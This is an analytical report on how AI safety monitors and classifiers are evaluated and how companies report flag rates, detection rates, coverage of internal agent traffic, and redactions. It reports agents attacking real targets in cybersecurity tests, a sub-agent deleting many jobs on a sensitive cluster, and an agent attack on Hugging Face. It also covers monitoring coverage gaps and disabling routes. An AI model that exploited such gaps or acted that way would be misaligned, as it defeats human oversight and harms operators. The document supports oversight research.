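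The figure for OpenAI comes from *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI. Offline monitoring means checking transcripts after the agent has acted.

| Monitor | Published figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% of queries flagged for refusal | Flag rate |
| Safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | Flag rate |
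| Search of old transcripts | 9.2 million of 481 million flagged | Flag rate |
| Classifier added to Fable 5 | Blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases | TPR for one technique |
| OpenAI's monitor of internal agents | Flags every transcript that employees flagged | TPR for cases people noticed |
| Safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch | Comparison of false alarms |
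| Anthropic's monitors of internal agents | Second stage cuts false positives about 185-fold | Comparison of false alarms |

Seven figures, none from Google DeepMind, can't show what is normal in the industry. GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about its offline monitoring. Full documents also contain more than the figures quoted from them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has about three pages on evaluations of its offline monitors.

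The flag rates in the table aren't comparable because they measure different things. If each of the 20 queries in a session independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions will contain a flag. For 5% of sessions to contain one, the rate per query would have to be about 0.26%. The safeguards on Fable 5 also cover cybersecurity, while the classifiers tested on Sonnet 4.5 traffic cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

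A TPR of 99% means little without an FPR, because a classifier that blocked every request would reach 100%. The 99% figure also covers only one technique. GovAI makes a similar objection to OpenAI's figure: if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a monitor can match them perfectly and still miss everything subtle.

### A month of live traffic

Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's system for blocking help with those weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran it as a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, meaning that it scored live traffic but didn't act on its decisions. A linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores on the log-odds scale, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model.

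The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per 100,000 queries, that is about 5,500 second checks and 50 refusals, or about one refusal for every 110 escalations. Engineers can use the escalation rate to estimate how much computing the second checks need, and the refusal rate to estimate how many users will be interrupted.

The 0.05% flag rate also limits the FPR. The share of traffic flagged is m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR, where m is the base rate, so the FPR can't be higher than 0.05%/(1 − m). When harm is rare, this limit is almost exactly 0.05%. Precision is still unknown. If ten queries in 100,000 were harmful and the system caught nine of them, 18% of its refusals would be correct. If only one in 100,000 was harmful, at most 2% would be correct.

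An AUROC would hardly reflect a classifier's performance at such low false-positive rates. The original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic. Lowering that rate to 0.05% removes 87% of refusals. But the two rates are only 0.0033 apart on the horizontal axis of an ROC plot, so changes to the curve between them can change the AUROC by at most 0.0033.

Raising a classifier's threshold lowers its refusal rate, so a lower refusal rate doesn't prove that the classifier is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested detection separately by having people try to defeat the system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is useful evidence about determined attackers, but it counts successful methods, whereas a TPR measures the share of harmful exchanges that the system catches.

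The paper also gives some evidence on whether thresholds still work when the traffic changes. An earlier, single-stage version, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat (a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots), refused 0.038% of production traffic. An older design with separate classifiers for prompts and responses, with the same target on WildChat, refused 0.073%. Both refused less than intended, whereas the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested raised far more false alarms on real prompts than on curated ones. Users benefit from fewer refusals, but a falling flag rate could also mean that harmful items are scoring lower.

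The main text gives no AUROC, mean score or score distribution, so readers can't work out what the system would do at another threshold. The 5.5% figure comes from a threshold on the probe's score and the 0.05% figure from a threshold on the combined score, so they aren't two points on the same curve.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

The mean score and AUROC describe only the items a monitor has scored, and Anthropic's offline monitors cover only part of the company's internal traffic. Mowshowitz quotes the August risk report's description of that coverage as of mid-July.

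| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking, from the most common agent software | Output | 100% |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls by the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
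| Any traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads both prompts and outputs also checks everything flagged by the one that reads only outputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of incidents in which models attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), all of those incidents happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. Whatever the monitor's AUROC, it has a one in 500 chance of reading any particular transcript, unless the other monitor has already flagged it. If an agent misbehaved in 100 transcripts and sampling was independent, the chance of reading at least one would be 18%, and it would take about 350 transcripts to raise that chance to 50%.

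Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The mid-July percentages are therefore out of date, which is a reason for companies to publish their monitoring coverage regularly.

The same blog post describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

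A much larger gap affected contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so a flag rate calculated from the logs would have been zero. A reader who saw only that rate could have concluded that the contractors had asked nothing dangerous. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

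### From an alarm to a human reviewer

People can't check every alarm. Anthropic's search of old transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9% of the total, and reading those at one minute each would take more than 75 years of full-time work. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools to examine them instead.

Its routine offline monitoring also has an automated second stage, which filters out common false positives and passes the most concerning cases to researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most true positives.

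Suppose a first-stage monitor flags half of 1,000 harmful transcripts and 1% of a million benign ones, producing 500 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. A second-stage filter that cuts false alarms 185-fold leaves 54 of them. If it also drops 60% of the real alarms, 200 remain. Precision rises from 5% to 79%, but the share of harmful transcripts that reach a person falls from 50% to 20%. Readers can't infer either change from the first stage's AUROC alone.

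GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting the share of synthetic attack transcripts that its monitors flag, but not the share that get through every later filter and reach human review. It recommends that companies publish that second share, along with the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. The second-stage losses that Mowshowitz describes are part of the information GovAI asks for.

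Readers can easily mistake a test of one component for a test of the whole system. Anthropic edited its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it to clarify that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

### What METR saw in the unredacted report

In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, based on the internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

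METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

The public version describes some weaknesses in general terms, including gaps in coverage that a sufficiently aware AI could predict and simple ways to disable the monitoring. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first found this reassuring, then decided it wasn't, because it means the worst known weaknesses are severe and the public can't assess them.

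This is one review of one company's report, and the reviewers read about the monitors without testing them, but it shows that omissions can favour the company. Readers of the public version could not correct for this, because they could not tell from a mean, an AUROC or a flag rate which cases the company had left out.

Redactions were heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the speed of AI research, not monitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which of its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. Companies could likewise list the monitor results they have measured but withheld.

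### Questions the two numbers leave open

The table sets out what someone relying on a monitor might want to know.

| Question | What the mean and AUROC give | Figure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many alarms will there be each day? | Nothing without the threshold | Share of live traffic flagged, and daily volume |
| How many of the alarms are real? | A wide range, and only if the FPR and calibration are known | Share of a random sample of alarms that reviewers confirm |
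| How much harm gets through? | A wide range, and only if the FPR is known | TPR of the whole pipeline at the threshold in use |
| Which kinds of harm get through? | Very little | TPR for each kind, with the number of test items |
| Does the threshold still hold? | Nothing | Flag rate over time, and FPR on recent benign traffic |
| Which traffic does the monitor read? | Nothing | Share read, for each type of traffic |

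An example for the second question is a calibrated monitor that reads a million items a day, 0.1% of them harmful. A report gives its mean score as 0.001 and its AUROC as 0.95. Even if the reader also knows the FPR is 1%, the limits derived earlier only narrow the TPR to between 0.10 and 0.91.

| | Lowest TPR | Equal-spread binormal | Highest TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
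| Real alarms | 100 | 500 | 910 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Harmful items missed | 900 | 500 | 90 |

If the FPR were 0.1% instead, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and between 10 and 901 true ones, so precision could be anywhere from 1% to 47%. The two-number report doesn't give the FPR, so its reader can't tell which of these cases applies either.

Reviewers can estimate a monitor's precision by checking a random sample of its alarms by hand. If they read 200 alarms and confirm ten, precision is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 9%. Anthropic's researchers read about 200 trajectories every four weeks. But the pipeline selects the most concerning ones for them, so the share that turn out to be real would overstate the precision of the monitor's alarms in general.

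The same method doesn't work for missed harm. In the middle column of the table, about one unflagged item in 2,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 200 unflagged items would contain no harmful ones about nine times in ten. Developers therefore plant synthetic attacks and count how many the monitor catches. The resulting TPR is a good estimate for real attacks only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them.

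### Advice on what to report

In 2025 guidance on AI models that support medical decisions, Van Calster and colleagues keep the AUROC but call three other things essential to report alongside it: a calibration plot, a measure of practical value such as net benefit, and a plot of the score distribution for each outcome.

For a monitor, the plot by outcome would show harmful and benign scores separately, so readers could find the TPR and FPR at any threshold, even if the monitor were uncalibrated. But the threshold for a 0.1% FPR depends on the top thousandth of the benign scores, which would be invisible in an ordinary histogram. A logarithmic axis or a table of high percentiles would make them visible.

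A calibration plot compares each score with the observed share of harmful items among those given that score. It matters when people or programs treat the scores as probabilities, and matters less when they only check whether a score passes a threshold. A plot made on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless wouldn't apply to live traffic with a different base rate.

Net benefit puts false alarms and real catches on one scale. The user first decides how many false alarms are worth accepting for one catch. Someone who would review 20 alarms to find one harmful item accepts 19 false alarms per catch, which corresponds to a risk threshold t of 1/20. Net benefit is then

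net benefit = m × TPR − (1 − m) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

The broad and sharp monitors described earlier have the same mean score and AUROC but quite different net benefits. On 100,000 items, the broad one caught 1,000 harmful items with 9,900 false alarms, and the sharp one caught 900 with none. The table expresses each monitor's net benefit as the number of harmful items that a monitor with no false alarms would need to catch to be equally useful.

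| False alarms accepted per catch | Broad monitor | Sharp monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 479 | 900 |
| 99 | 900 | 900 |
| 199 | 950 | 900 |

An operator with little time for review should choose the sharp monitor, and an operator who considers a missed attack worse than 100 false alarms should choose the broad one. A report that plots net benefit over a range of trade-offs, which statisticians call a decision curve, lets each operator compare monitors at their own trade-off. Calculating net benefit requires a base rate, and developers of safety monitors may not know how much of their live traffic is harmful. They could publish the TPR and FPR and let readers supply a base rate.

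Alignment researchers more often ask for the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues do nearly this when they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat before comparing them. At that setting, about 1.4% of the attacks in a collection of about 7,000 red-team exchanges succeeded against their best probe. The log-space AUROC described earlier covers a range of low FPRs in one number, but a TPR at a stated FPR is easier to turn into a count of missed attacks.

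Even in a test with 10,000 benign items, ten false alarms are consistent with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Reports that give a TPR and FPR should therefore also give the numbers of harmful and benign items tested.

### The case for short reports

There are good reasons to keep a report short. Researchers can use the AUROC to compare monitors on the same test set even if their scores are on different scales. When Gao compared monitors on the same task, those with higher AUROCs usually detected more. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable, because each company chooses its own test items.

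Companies also have reasons for secrecy. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, the company redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In the August 2026 report, the company withheld details of its monitoring's weaknesses partly to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. A future model that had read those details could use them to disable its monitor.

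These reasons apply to examples, prompts and known ways around a monitor, but much less to percentiles. A developer could publish the share of harmful items that score above 90%, 99% and 99.9% of benign ones while keeping the items, scores and threshold private. Those three shares would distinguish the three binormal monitors described earlier, which all have an AUROC of 0.95.

Publishing the shares would give attackers a little help. If they learned that a monitor catches 90% of attacks, they would know that about one in ten gets through, but they wouldn't know which ones. A breakdown by kind of harm is more sensitive, because it would show attackers where the monitor is weakest. A company could publish results for broad categories and give the detailed ones to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did when it showed METR all the redacted text of its 2025 pilot report.

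A drawback of relying on evaluators is that everyone else must trust their judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can check their conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra adds that AI companies learn from one another mainly through public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Researchers at these companies read one another's system cards and risk reports for practical guidance on monitoring, but find too little detail in them.

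Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. A monitor report could similarly withhold prompts and code but give percentiles for harmful and benign scores, the size of the test, and the share of each type of traffic that the monitor reads. Anthropic has already published those shares for its internal agents.
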